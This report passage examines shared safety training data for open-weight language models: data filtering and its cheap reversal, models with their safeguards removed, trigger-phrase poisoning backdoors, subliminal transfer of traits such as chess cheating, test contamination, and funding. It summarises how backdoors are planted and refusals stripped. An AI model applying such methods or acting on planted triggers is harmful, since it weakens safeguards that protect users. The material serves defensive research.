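Developers can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous facts in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data for some of the models, but not others, to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

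The stronger filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents. The weaker filter treated the pretraining text the same way but passed suspicious midtraining documents to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them. Running the filters took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

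The team tested the models on harmless questions about laboratory biology that indicate whether a model knows the dangerous subject. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing a list of options. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The team then fine-tuned them on the kind of text it had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

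Removing a refusal is easier than restoring missing knowledge because a model that refuses still has the knowledge. Removing the refusal mostly means changing how the model begins its answers, and that one change affects thousands of topics at once. If a model was never trained on a subject, someone has to find texts that contain the missing facts and train the model on them for much longer, because learning one fact does little to teach it the others.

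A fine-tuning dataset cannot give this protection, because developers apply it after the model has already learned from its pretraining data. It can train the model not to discuss a subject, but it leaves most of the model's knowledge of that subject in the weights. Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from finished models, a technique called unlearning, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can usually reverse it within dozens of training steps. A group could instead share a filter for pretraining data, but only developers who pretrain their own models could use it. Alignment documents are also limited to those developers, and they don't remove any knowledge.

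Filtering also doesn't seem to work for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from *Safety Pretraining*, which were trained on filtered and rewritten web pages, were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and few documents contain those facts, whereas it can be rude or compliant without any particular knowledge.

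Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard after pretraining prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tried. A model that can search the web may therefore find much of what its developer filtered out.

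Partial filtering may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. Anthropic had more success with a classifier that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and that the model kept its useful abilities.

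### How long filtering lasts

The computing cost of reversing a filter is low even when the number of steps sounds large. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 60 times as much as training a similar model on a thousand safety examples, but one modern GPU can still do it in nine hours. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

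Obtaining that data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on an existing research collection of 24,453 documents. Its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests, even though its contents are fairly harmless. An attacker would need expert help to assemble something more dangerous. Nobody has measured how much work that would take, or how well a model would learn from a poorer collection.

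Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get. In October 2026 they published experiments on protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as a chat model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to design medicines, but someone could also use them to make a virus more dangerous. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

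The filtering worked, and worked better on larger models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the team scored them by how well their predictions matched the ranking from laboratory experiments. When the team increased the model size from 8 million parameters to 3 billion, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, but the filtered models' score rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

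When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, their performance returned to that of the unfiltered models, or very close to it. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. It took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.5% of the roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ used to pretrain the model.

Restoring the ability to fill in viral sequences did take more computing in larger models. The model with 650 million parameters needed about ten times as much as the one with 150 million, and the largest needed three to six times as much again. Restoring much larger models might therefore take a great deal of computing, but the team had no way to test this. It trained each model only once, and most of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses. It also measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, not their ability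 to cause harm.

These results are more consistent with Deep Ignorance than they first appear. Both filters were easy to reverse for someone with the right data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues could leave the cost of collecting them out of their estimate, but good text about making weapons is harder to find. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that models of biological sequences can quickly recover some of the excluded knowledge. Stephen Casper said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025). That is true of the attempts in Deep Ignorance but too strong as a general rule.

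### How many people use models without safeguards

Safety training still matters for people who use a model with its safeguards intact. How much it matters depends on how many people do so, and researchers have only indirect evidence of that number.

Open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such original models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies for use on ordinary computers. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to 338 after someone automated the work in late 2025. Deleting an original does little to limit access, because each has more than two copies on average, mostly in other people's accounts. These totals are approximate because a language model classified the models and nobody checked its accuracy.

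Other counts use different definitions. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 models of one modified type on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories by searching for terms such as "uncensored". The terms also included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models made for other purposes. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models.

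These repositories made up about 0.4 per cent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face in September 2025. People had downloaded them 43.1 million times, slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one person may download a model many times and another may get it from a friend. Most people also use open models through a website or app rather than downloading them. The evidence favours the default more clearly among those services, since in October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter.

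Far more people seem to use models modified for ordinary reasons than models modified to remove safety. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning. Some of these have probably become less safe by accident, which shared data could help to prevent.

A few users can do most of the damage, so the modified models can be harmful even if few people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend such models, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes criminals who run paid services using these models. The models run on private machines, so their makers can't see what people ask them. People who want an uncensored model can also download one without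 knowing how to make it.

Many people with bad intentions may not need a modified model. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, almost a third of responses from AI models with their safeguards intact gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts. Better safety training would make that help harder to get for people who ask whichever chatbot is at hand, but it would not stop someone willing to look for another model.

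## Publishing the data without adding new risks

Anyone can download a public safety dataset, including people who want to misuse it, and a fault in the data reaches every model trained on it. Publishers can reduce these risks by choosing carefully what to release and checking it first.

### Harmful answers in safety data

Some safety datasets contain the kind of answers they are supposed to prevent, because preference training and guard models need bad answers as well as good ones. BeaverTails, for instance, includes thousands of answers labelled unsafe. Training a model on the bad answers, or on the data with its labels swapped, will make it more harmful. Adapters can also make models less safe, and the Safety Direction Adapter comes with a warning about misuse.

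Publishing harmful answers as training data adds little to what an attacker can already do. A hundred harmful examples are enough to undo a model's refusals, and attackers can already download thousands of models without refusals. The content of the answers is a greater risk, because accurate instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whether or not anyone trains on them, so a publisher should keep such details out of the negative examples too. A rejected answer that agrees to help and then stays vague should still be useful, since much of the difference between complying and refusing lies in the first few words.

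| Release option | What developers can do with it | How someone could misuse it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers only | supervised fine-tuning | as a list of harmful requests | no negative examples for preference training |
| Prompts, rules and a grader | generate their own answers or use reinforcement learning | by rewarding the answers that the grader scores as unsafe | developers need more computing power and must check the results |
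| Access on request | use everything, including harmful answers | by getting approved dishonestly or leaking the data | somebody has to vet applicants, and small teams may give up |

Most developers could work with the first two, so a publisher can make those public and share the harmful answers only with people who explain why they need them.

### Planted examples

A widely used dataset is an attractive target for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that change how a model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests don't include the phrase, so the model passes them.

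In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed the trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

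Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to using a shared safety dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a trigger and received an answer. The model learned to comply when it saw the trigger and mostly kept refusing when it didn't. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, so a developer can't count on other data to dilute the poison.

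Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They pretrained no model above 13 billion parameters and tested only simple behaviours. They also assumed that the attacker could already edit the data, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to get examples past a careful publisher. They released neither their code nor their data, to avoid helping attackers.

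Reading a sample of the data is a weak defence against poisoning. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a 29 per cent chance of seeing none of them, and a reviewer who sees only one could easily take it for a mistake. A few people can read all of a dataset as small as STAR-1. For a larger one, the publisher can run a grader over every answer that models are meant to imitate and inspect each harmful request that received help. This would find the backdoor in the fine-tuning experiment even if nobody knew the trigger, but it would miss a backdoor whose examples all look harmless.

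Publishers should also record who contributed each example, so they can remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be malicious. A published checksum, a short code calculated from the file, lets users detect an altered copy.

### Traits inherited from the model that wrote the data

Language models write most new safety data, and they can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.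 Cloud and colleagues used a similar method to pass misaligned behaviour from teacher to student.

In the 2025 experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, a matrix J converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in output, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

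Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student started from different weights, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Some transfer is still possible when the teacher and student don't share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of number experiments on small base models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The table shows how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and by how much in those cases.

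| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

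A different starting point thus usually makes the effect much weaker. In larger chat models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no clear transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights of a small model, so changing the training method is not a dependable defence.

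More complicated traits can also pass between copies of the same model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday instructions. Training on those answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27 to 60 per cent. In another experiment, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which an ordinary text dataset doesn't include.

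This complicates the advice to let each model write its own answers, because teacher and student are then the same model. This is safe if the developer uses a clean copy and knows exactly what instructions it received. The risk is higher when a publisher generates answers with, for instance, a modified Qwen model and gives them to people who fine-tune Qwen. The publisher should name the exact model and release the full prompts.

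Using several models to write the data may also help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that preference data from a single pair of models carried extra signals, and that models trained on it got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones without improving as expected. Using a single model as the judge has a similar risk, since *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge can pass on its preference through the answers it picks as better.

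Publishers can now look for hidden traits before anyone trains on the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a way to search for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset. The method first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the resulting prompt named the teacher's favourite animal.

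The method also worked on real preference data. Hu and colleagues selected subsets of Tulu 2.5, a public Ai2 dataset, that made models flattering or misaligned, including models other than the one used to select them. Their method then produced prompts describing the trait. Selecting subsets this way is a second form of dual use, because an attacker could publish one without writing any harmful sentences. The prompts may miss traits that are hard to express as an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched what their student models had learned about counting letters.

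### Overlap with common tests

A shared dataset that overlaps with a common safety test inflates the score of every model trained on it. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists cleaned versions of datasets that overlapped with Ai2's safety tests. The clean-up removed 5.4 per cent of a set of real users' conversations with GPT-4, 1.1 per cent of WildGuardMix and 0.7 per cent of WildJailbreak. Even the smallest of these shares is about 1,800 of WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples, and many safety tests have only a few hundred questions.

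Checking training data for overlap with only a few tests is not enough. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard model, compared the model's training data with four of its own test sets before training. A later check of the other tests it used found overlaps of 27.1 per cent for a Russian test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), 10.0 per cent for a set of jailbreaks and 3.2 per cent for ToxicChat. The search could not detect overlap between a question and its translation. Overly strict matching can also discard too much data. The paper's first rule compared strings of four characters and removed more than nine-tenths of the data.

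Outsiders can't easily find this overlap by testing a finished model. *WildTrace* (2026) tested Olmo 3 with a method designed to detect preference training data. The method averaged at most 0.525 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The publisher therefore has to search the data for shared wording and similar meaning, and state which tests it checked and how much overlap it found.

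Testing models on new prompts provides a further check. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models' average results on fixed refusal tests correlated at 0.73 with their results on newly generated prompts. For Anthropic's red-team prompts, which several public datasets reuse, the correlation was only 0.31. This may be because models were trained on those prompts, or because the old prompts are too easy to distinguish current models.

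### Disagreement over what to refuse

A shared dataset spreads its authors' views of what a model should refuse, and countries disagree about many cases. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Growing a cannabis plant at home is legal in Germany and a serious offence in Singapore. A dataset that teaches models to refuse all questions about growing cannabis would impose one country's rule on users in another.

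People within one project also disagree, as NVIDIA's annotators did, and graders add their own judgements. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared a Llama and a Qwen model as judges, and their verdicts differed mostly on answers that gave indirect help or combined help with warnings.

One response is to limit the shared data to requests that nearly everyone would refuse, such as help with planning an attack. STAR-1 took this approach when it dropped political controversies. A narrower dataset is easier to review, and developers in many countries could accept it. But the model would still handle disputed requests the way its original developer trained it to, which users may like even less.

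Local versions can handle those requests and improve the answers to others. Someone in crisis needs a helpline that operates in their country, and local reviewers are more likely to recognise a local slur. But each version needs its own writing, review and testing, and a government could present a list of banned opinions as a local safety standard.

The two approaches can be combined by keeping the core separate from optional local additions, each with named authors and written rules. Developers can then see what an addition does and choose whether to include it. Testers should also report political refusals separately from refusals of harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B refused 9 or 13 per cent of political prompts, depending on the test set, compared with 4 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Qwen3-8B also answered far fewer harmful requests,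 so a single refusal score would make it look safer while hiding its higher rate of political refusals.

### Tracing faults to individual examples

Open data also lets outsiders find faults that the publisher missed. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, published in June 2026 by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the company Goodfire, examined Dolci, the preference dataset that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. In September, Ai2 (2026) explained that Goodfire had relied on Ai2's public data, training recipes and intermediate versions of the model.

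The method predicts what a model will learn before anyone trains it. The researchers run both answers from each pair through a model and split its activations into features, which correspond to concepts such as refusing or adding links. If a feature appears more often in the preferred answers, training should strengthen it. The predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in what changed after training for features across the whole dataset, and 58 per cent for behaviour on particular kinds of prompt.

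Training on Dolci improved models' general abilities but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The team traced part of this to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, often because the request was dressed up as fiction. It then tested several fixes on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was to remove the pairs. Another, called reward shaping, changed the reward r for each answer to

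r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in ability.

The search also found faults that nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that some of Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs taught models to write enthusiastic stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish, while others taught them to praise nonsensical physics theories or invent web links on sensitive subjects. Bhalla and colleagues also found that training made a model better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. Their fixes reduced these four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Goodfire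 is building the method into a product, so independent tests would be valuable.

A separate project gives reason for caution about removing examples. Rosser and Lee trained a version of Olmo 3 on supervised examples, then retrained it without those that seemed most responsible for various unwanted behaviours. For most behaviours, this worked little better than removing examples at random. The exception was refusal, which is encouraging for a safety dataset. In earlier work on OLMo 2, Goodfire reduced a harmful behaviour by 63 per cent by removing the examples it had flagged, and by 78 per cent by swapping their preferred and rejected answers instead.

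Goodfire needed both answers from every pair to do this. A publisher that withholds harmful rejected answers also makes such faults harder to find, so it should give independent auditors access to the complete data.

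## Who would maintain, apply and pay for it

A shared safety dataset soon starts to go out of date, as developers release new models and attackers find new ways around refusals. NVIDIA stopped maintaining its safety recipe in less than a year. A funder therefore has to plan for maintenance in the years after publication, and for persuading developers to use the data.

### The recurring work

A maintainer would have to repeat these tasks for as long as people rely on the data:

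- Test the data on each new model family, and train a new adapter for every family that has one.
- Keep up with chat formats. Each family marks the user's turns and the model's turns in its own way, and a mistake here can teach a model to stop too early or to print the markers.
- Write examples for agents. Most existing safety examples end after one answer, but an agent may find a harmful instruction on a web page, or reach the harmful step only after ten harmless ones.
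- Add languages and local versions.
- Write new test prompts when the old ones have leaked into training data.
- Answer reports from users, and correct or withdraw bad examples.

The maintainer can delete an example from the next version of a dataset, but cannot recall old copies or retrain the models that learned from them. If the maintainer numbers each version and publishes a list of every withdrawn example and the reason for withdrawing it, developers can check whether a fault affects a model already in use.

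### A yearly budget

The table estimates the cost of this work for a medium-sized project. All the quantities and prices are assumptions. The staff are a lead editor, two engineers and one person who helps developers apply the data.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $800,000 |
| Review | 20,000 new or changed examples, two reviewers, 3 minutes each, $60 an hour | $120,000 |
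| Languages | 1,000 prompts in each of 10 languages, 15 minutes each, $60 an hour | $150,000 |
| Testing | 40 models, 500 GPU-hours each, $3 an hour | $60,000 |
| Outside audit | one a year, including attempts to break the trained models | $150,000 |
| Legal advice, hosting, administration | | $120,000 |
| Total | | $1,400,000 |

Computing is about 4 per cent of the total, because a training run costs only a few dollars and even the tests cost little compared with salaries. An English-only version with two staff and no outside audit would cost about $700,000.

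### The hash-sharing database

The accounts of an older shared safety resource provide a rough check on this budget. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit founded by four technology companies, has run a database of hashes for its members since 2017. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, in this case a terrorist image, video or document. When a user uploads something, a platform calculates its hash and checks the database for a match. If there is one, the platform decides for itself whether to remove the upload.

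GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists total spending of $3.24 million for the year. GIFCT spent about $216,000 on its database and its response to attacks combined, and $1.23 million, nearly six times as much, on supporting members. Some of the staff time spent on the database may appear under other headings. Even so, the figures suggest that helping people use a shared resource can cost much more than maintaining it.

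The companies that pay for GIFCT also run it. Its board provides the operating budget. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the board, and the other members can elect up to two more companies to join them. In 2025 GIFCT made membership fees compulsory to spread the cost. X, one of the founders, left that year. Governments and outside experts sit on a committee that can only advise.

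Sixteen civil-society groups criticised this arrangement in a letter that Human Rights Watch (2020) published. They feared that governments would use their influence at GIFCT to get lawful speech removed worldwide without going to court. They also objected that nobody outside the member companies could see what the hashes stood for, and asked for an independent audit. Each company added entries using its own definition of terrorism, and the groups expected small platforms without reviewers to delete every match automatically, including material that might be evidence of war crimes.

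GIFCT has since commissioned a human rights assessment and published the rules for adding hashes. Members have been slower to check the entries. By the end of 2025, they had left feedback on only about 2 per cent of the database's 2.4 million hashes, though most of that feedback agreed with the entry. The database first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list, was extended to live-streamed attacks in 2019, and later to attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda.

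Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among specialists, warns of this kind of growth. The specialists wanted people to be able to challenge an entry and get wrongly removed content back. One participant said that refusing to use such databases probably carried greater risks to human rights than using them, particularly for children.

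A safety dataset is easier to inspect than a hash database because outsiders can read its examples, while nobody can turn a hash back into a video. The complaint about small platforms still applies. A team of four that mixes in 1,000 examples without reading them adopts the dataset creators' view of what to refuse, and the team's users have no obvious place to complain. GIFCT's members sometimes remove hashes because privacy rules have made them delete the original files, leaving nothing to recheck. A dataset's maintainer should keep the source of each example and the reasoning behind it so that a later reviewer can reconsider it.

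### ROOST and open moderation models

A newer non-profit, Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), gives away software for moderating online platforms. Its founding partners include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox, several foundations and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. At its launch, it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $6.8 million a year (ROOST, 2025). The budget above would take about a fifth of that yearly amount.

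ROOST also distributes open-weight guard models through the ROOST Model Community. The first was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges content by whatever policy the user writes. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes it as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw, because OpenAI released it under the permissive Apache 2 licence. Mistral, a French AI company, later contributed Shieldstral, which it built partly to screen its fine-tuning datasets, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. Either model could act as the grader in a shared safety dataset, though somebody would first have to test how well it follows the dataset's rules.

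OpenAI has shared a set of policies on protecting teenagers through the same community, but says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies. A dataset that relied on such donations would have gaps wherever a donor preferred to keep its work private.

ROOST's roadmap rules out creating new detection models, which it leaves to partners. As of May 2026, more than a year after its launch, ROOST had not hired any full-time engineers for its development team. A contributor may be able to fix a program in two months of spare time, but testing 40 models a year needs paid staff. However, a 2026 partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, covers datasets and evaluation as well as tools (ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026)), so training data would not be far from ROOST's present work.

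Control at ROOST is more dispersed than at GIFCT. ROOST's inaugural board includes Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the president of Mozilla (François, *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*). The board appoints a technical committee to set the overall direction, and each project's maintainers make the daily decisions. Donors still have influence, since the committee listed in ROOST's *Who we are* includes employees of Roblox, Discord and OpenAI.

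The open licences provide another safeguard. ROOST's *Project Roles* points out that anyone unhappy with ROOST's decisions can fork a project, meaning copy it and continue it elsewhere. Forking would also let someone take over a dataset whose maintainer lost interest, but the new maintainer would get only the files and would still have to find money for reviewers and tests.

### Possible maintainers

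The table compares the main candidates. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety test, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that contributed to the Deep Ignorance paper.

| Candidate | Reason to do the work | Money | Trust across borders | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | sells chips to people who run open models | ample | limited by US–China rivalry | large datasets, but an abandoned recipe |
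| OpenAI, Anthropic | reputation, and less misuse of AI in general | ample | low among competitors | free specifications; OpenAI has also released guard models |
| Ai2 | needs safety data for its own models | donations and grants | helped by publishing its data and methods | has reused and extended its safety data since 2024 |
| ROOST | sharing safety tools is its purpose | about $6.8 million a year | mixed board, mostly American founders | distributes other groups' models |
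| MLCommons | its members want comparable tests | member companies | moderate | experience with tests more than training data |
| EleutherAI | open research | small | helped by independence from the large laboratories | widely used testing software |
| Hugging Face | a safer and more useful website | commercial income | high, since developers everywhere publish there | hosts models and data, and maintains training libraries |
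| Government institutes such as AISI | public safety | state budgets | low where governments are rivals | strong testing, little shared training data |

A company has the money but can drop the project when its plans change, and competitors may suspect that the data favours the company's models. A government institute would be steadier, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to want a foreign government's training data, and the groups that criticised GIFCT would have good reason to object to a state deciding what models refuse. MLCommons has a different conflict because it would write both the training data and the tests, and would have to keep the two strictly apart.

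Ai2 is the best candidate to write and test the data. It trains open models, it needs the result itself, and Goodfire could find faults in its preference data only because Ai2 had published it. Ai2 would be less convincing as the sole judge of what people in Jakarta or Lagos should be able to ask a model, so a separate body could own the rules and hear complaints. That body could have reviewers from several countries, with no funder paying more than about a third of the cost. ROOST could host it, and Hugging Face could distribute the files. Splitting the work would slow it down, but the project would survive if one organisation changed its plans.

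### What research grants pay for

In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the Inkling models, began offering researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested topic is safety training that persists through later changes, including ordinary fine-tuning, which can remove it by accident. The selection criteria in the company's *Safety Research Grants* also suit shared data, because they favour methods that are easy to reproduce and apply in different settings.

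The credits would cover most of the $60,000 for testing in the budget above, but they can't be used to pay a reviewer. They expire after 12 months, and the company offers up to six months of support. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) adds that the grant does not cover university overheads and that government employees cannot apply, which would exclude AISI's staff. Anything the researchers publish must have an open licence, which a shared dataset needs. But if the work uses the company's materials or mentions the company, the researchers need its written approval before publishing, which is awkward for anyone who finds a fault in an Inkling model.

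Such grants suit the research needed before a dataset is built, such as the portability test or a comparison of safety mixes. They do little to support routine maintenance in its third year. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, an earlier scheme, comes slightly closer because it offers grants from $5,000 for open-source software as well as research.

Charitable foundations can pay salaries. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, on anything from computing credits to founding a new organisation. One year of the budget above would be 3.5 per cent of that. The money for a shared dataset exists, but a maintainer would need funding committed for several years, and most research grants end when the paper comes out.

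### Routes to adoption

Adoption by the original developer would still reach the most people. But free safety data has been available since 2022, and developers still release some capable models with weak safeguards. A maintainer would have to find out why, perhaps by offering to run the training and tests for the developer.

Companies that host open models could also apply the data. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can offer these models to customers, and that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. That leaves little money for safety work, so a free adapter with published test results would suit hosts. They may still avoid it if customers complain about extra refusals.

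Fine-tuning services such as Tinker are well placed to prevent accidental loss of alignment. Customers already send their training data to the service, which could mix in safety examples unless the customer declines. If safety examples make up 10 per cent of the combined data and are of average length, training takes about 11 per cent more computing. The service could then show the customer safety test results from before and after fine-tuning.

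Many people fine-tune models on their own computers with free training libraries, such as Hugging Face's TRL. A library could load suitable safety data by default. Most users keep default settings, so the choice of data would affect the safety of many models. The wrong data can make a model less safe, as BeaverTails did, so the library would need to load only data that has passed tests on the user's model family, and none if no such data exists.

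Hugging Face could also label derivatives with their test results. Few derivatives' descriptions currently mention safety. The label should show the attack success and over-refusal rates for both the derivative and the original model. Rewarding only low attack success rates would encourage people to publish models that refuse everything.

Labels matter only if somebody acts on them. A hospital can require a supplier to show results after fine-tuning, and a government can do the same for everything it buys. GIFCT offers some evidence that conditions work when they come with practical help. To join, a platform must publish rules against terrorist content, report regularly on what it removes and commit to respecting human rights, and GIFCT advises applicants on how to meet these conditions. In 2025, while working with GIFCT's advisers, three platforms published their first transparency report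 and six publicly committed to human rights. The numbers are small, and the platforms had chosen to apply.

### Whether Chinese developers would use it

Leading Chinese developers could use an open dataset without needing permission. Chinese researchers built two of the largest early safety datasets, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests.

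Chinese rules also give developers a reason to train refusals. A 2024 technical standard for public chatbots in China requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. On another set of questions that the model should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. Developers could use well-made harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones to meet both targets. But the standard also covers political content, and because it applies to public services in China, it does not protect someone who downloads the weights in Brazil.

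Customers abroad have put little pressure on these companies to make their models safer. The Manhattan Institute's proposal attributes the popularity of Chinese open-weight models mainly to price. It also cites US government tests that found them far easier to jailbreak than American ones, yet developers usually build on them anyway. If safety doesn't win customers, companies may have little commercial reason to use even a free dataset, since doing so takes engineering time and may make their models somewhat less useful.

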